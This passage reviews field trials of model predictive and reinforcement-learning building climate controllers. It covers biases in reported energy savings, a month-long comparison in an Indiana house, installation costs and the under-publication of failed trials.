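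About a quarter of the tests, 54 of 206, compared the new controller's measured energy use with a simulation of the old controller. Khabbazi and colleagues point out that a building model's errors are often as large as the 10 to 20% saving that researchers are trying to detect. Researchers also adjust such models by hand while under pressure to publish impressive results, and they may unintentionally choose settings that make the old controller look wasteful. The review had too few tests with simulated baselines to check statistically whether their reported savings differed from those of other tests.

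In commercial buildings, the average saving was 27% in tests of partial control, against 13% in whole-building tests. The statistical comparison pairs every partial test with every whole-building test, and the saving was larger in the partial test in about 71% of the 1,040 pairs. If the two kinds of test had the same distribution of savings, a difference this large would occur by chance about four times in a thousand (p = 0.004).

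The review suggests that the difference comes from heat flowing between rooms. Suppose two adjacent rooms are at 20 °C, and one loses 0.1 kW to the outdoors for each degree of temperature difference and exchanges heat with the other at the same rate. When it is 0 °C outdoors, that room needs 2 kW of heat. If a new controller lowers it to 18 °C while its neighbor stays at 20 °C, it loses only 1.8 kW to the outdoors and gains 0.2 kW through the wall, so its heater supplies 1.6 kW. The measured saving at that heater is 20%, but the neighbor's heater now supplies an extra 0.2 kW, so the true saving is 10%.

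Heat flow may not explain the whole gap. The comparison still included tests shorter than a week, and partial tests may have been shorter on average. Researchers who control only a few rooms can also choose rooms where the old controller worked badly.

Short tests inflate savings because a building stores heat. A new controller starts with walls and floors that the old one has warmed, and it can save energy by letting them cool. After the test, the old controller uses extra energy to warm them again. The concrete floor in an earlier example released about 22 kWh when it cooled by 2 °C. In a house that needs 100 kWh of heat a day, that is 7% of the heat in a three-day test but 0.7% in a thirty-day test.

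In homes, reported energy savings averaged 57% in tests shorter than a week and 22% in longer tests. The review's text labels these figures as cost savings, but its chart labels them as energy savings and gives cost savings of 42% and 16%. The energy comparison includes only four short tests, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

The review had 53 tests left after removing those with any of the three problems and others with incomplete reports. Average energy savings were 22% in homes and 15% in commercial buildings, and average cost savings were 16% and 13%. Individual energy savings ranged from −0.4% to 60.4%. The average for homes includes no reinforcement learning tests, because the three in the review lasted three, five and five days.

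Only 9% of the papers gave a confidence interval for their savings. Khabbazi and colleagues recommend that researchers measure the baseline in the same building or a similar one nearby, control the whole building or account for heat from neighboring rooms, and run the test for at least a week and preferably a month or more. Researchers can follow this advice by alternating the two controllers in two-week blocks and leaving out the first few days of each block, when the building still holds heat stored under the other controller.

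Even when the baseline is measured, part of the saving can come from replacing poor controls. In the California office, Pritoni and colleagues report that MPC cut energy use and costs by roughly 50 to 60% in summer, mostly by reducing simultaneous heating and cooling. The old controls wasted energy by reheating air to keep a minority of the offices comfortable. The saving is real, but a technician might have achieved some of it by correcting the old controls.

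The size of the savings also depends on what is measured. On a university campus in the same project, MPC used a tank of chilled water to cut the cooling plant's load by about 80% during the six most expensive hours of the day, but energy costs fell by only about 10%. All the test sites used made-up prices based on California grid conditions, so the cost savings are not reductions in actual bills.

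### A month with each controller in one house

Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, avoided all three problems. They tested both methods in the occupied house in West Lafayette, Indiana, where a learned controller could act only through the thermostat. Three of these researchers also worked on the review by Khabbazi's group.

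The house dates from the 1920s, has 208 m² of floor space, and uses an air-to-air heat pump with electric backup heating. Every hour, each controller planned the next 24 hours and sent the thermostat a setpoint. The software never allowed a setpoint below 17 °C. The occupants wanted 18 °C from midnight to 6 am and 20 °C for the rest of the day.

Both controllers used the same kind of simple heat-storage model. For the MPC, the researchers fitted the model step by step and tuned the penalty for discomfort by hand. The learned controller used model-based reinforcement learning and needed no separate simulator. It fitted its model and the weights in its objective by imitating a month of the thermostat's records, then updated both every night.

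MPC and normal thermostat control took turns in the winter of 2022–23, which gave 23 usable days of MPC and 65 of the baseline. The learned controller ran from January 23 to February 23, 2025, and also gave 23 usable days. To correct for weather, the group modeled daily energy use as

E = β · (x₀ − T)

where T is the day's average outdoor temperature and x₀, about 9.8 °C, is the temperature at which heating stops. The slope β was 5.25 kWh per degree for the baseline, 4.29 for MPC and 4.14 for the learned controller. On a day that averages −5 °C, these give about 78, 63 and 61 kWh. The ratio between the slopes gives the saving, which is the same at every outdoor temperature.

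| | Baseline | MPC | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving at the same outdoor temperature | – | 18.1% | 20.9% |
| 95% confidence interval | – | 4.4 to 30.9% | 2.6 to 38.3% |
| Saving at the same indoor–outdoor difference | – | 11.3% | 8.0% |
| 95% confidence interval | – | 7.3 to 15.2% | 4.1 to 11.9% |
| Average indoor temperature | 19.9 °C | 19.1 °C | 18.3 °C |
| Predicted share of people dissatisfied | 7.3% | 9.9% | 13.5% |

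The intervals for the savings overlap almost completely, so the trial does not show that either controller saves more. If day-to-day variation stayed the same, halving the width of the intervals would take about four times as many days, or roughly a whole heating season for each controller.

More than half of the learned controller's saving came from keeping the house cooler. With the learned controller, the house averaged 1.2 °C below the temperature the occupants had asked for, while with the baseline it averaged 0.4 °C above. The saving fell to 8.0% when the group compared days with the same difference between indoor and outdoor temperature, which removes the effect of a cooler house.

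The occupants reported discomfort three times during the learned controller's month. The first time was on the second day, when the house grew cold before the controller had adapted. The other two times, the house was at 18 °C, which was the target at the time. A log of time outside the temperature limits would not have shown either of these two complaints, so operators need a way to receive complaints as well as temperature data.

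Faults in outside data services and the measurement system interrupted the learned controller five times, for about seven days in total. Each fault took between half a day and two days of work to fix. The analysis left out any day with less than 20 hours of operation, which is reasonable for comparing algorithms, but an owner also pays for the excluded days. If the house saved nothing on seven days out of 30, the saving over the month would be about 16%.

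Outages can also introduce errors into the training data of a controller that keeps learning, because the software may record a command that never reached the thermostat. Mulayim and colleagues recommend reading the setpoint back from the thermostat before training on that hour's data.

The controller's estimate of how much sunlight warms the house became negative, which is physically impossible because it means that sunshine would cool the house. The group thinks this probably happened because the controller did not experiment, so its data contained little information about the house, and because the thermostat often delivered a different amount of heat than the controller had planned. Most of the model's parameters were still changing when the month ended. Checking learned parameters against physical limits would be another easy way for operators to spot problems.

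The baseline comparison is weaker for the learned controller than for MPC, because almost two years separate the learned controller's measurements from the baseline's. The correction accounts for outdoor temperature but not for sunshine, wear on the heat pump or changes in how the occupants used the house.

The group estimates that installing an existing version of the learned controller in another house would take six engineer-days, against nine for MPC. Sensors and connections account for four days in both cases. The group was new to such installations, and the learned controller reused equipment, software and knowledge from the MPC project. Neither installation would make economic sense for an ordinary home, because one engineer-day in the United States can cost more than $1,000, which equals several years of energy savings.

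Larger buildings can spread the cost. Khabbazi and colleagues cite an MPC project in a commercial building that spent $975 on control hardware and expected to recover its costs in 13 heating months. They also cite a Swiss project whose researchers warned that engineering costs may outweigh the savings.

### Trials that nobody publishes

All 104 papers in the review reported benefits. These controllers may usually work, or teams whose controllers failed may have had less to publish or found it harder to get published. The review covered only peer-reviewed papers and left out theses and technical reports, where a failed trial might be more likely to appear.

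Even if every trial is measured honestly, published savings will be too high on average if teams publish only favorable results. Suppose a controller truly saves 5%, and each trial measures that saving with a standard error of nine percentage points, about the same as in the learned controller's trial in Indiana. By chance, more than a quarter of trials would show a loss. If those trials went unpublished, the average published saving would be about 9%, almost twice the true value.

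Published papers also omit details that readers need to judge them. Khabbazi and colleagues had to ask the researchers for information missing from 45 of the 104 papers. Few trials report how often a safeguard or an operator overrode the controller, and some, like those in Indiana and the Swiss office, exclude days with outages from the results.

The FLEXLAB trial is unusual because the researchers described a failure on a hot day and examined its possible causes. The failure rate of learned controllers cannot be calculated from published trials because nobody knows how many trials were started, or how many were stopped after a few bad days.

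Khabbazi and colleagues offer a checklist covering the test protocol, building, tariff and climate, which researchers can attach to a paper and reviewers can check. It would improve reports of published trials. Counting unpublished trials would require teams to announce each trial before it starts, with its planned length and the measures they will report, as medical researchers do.
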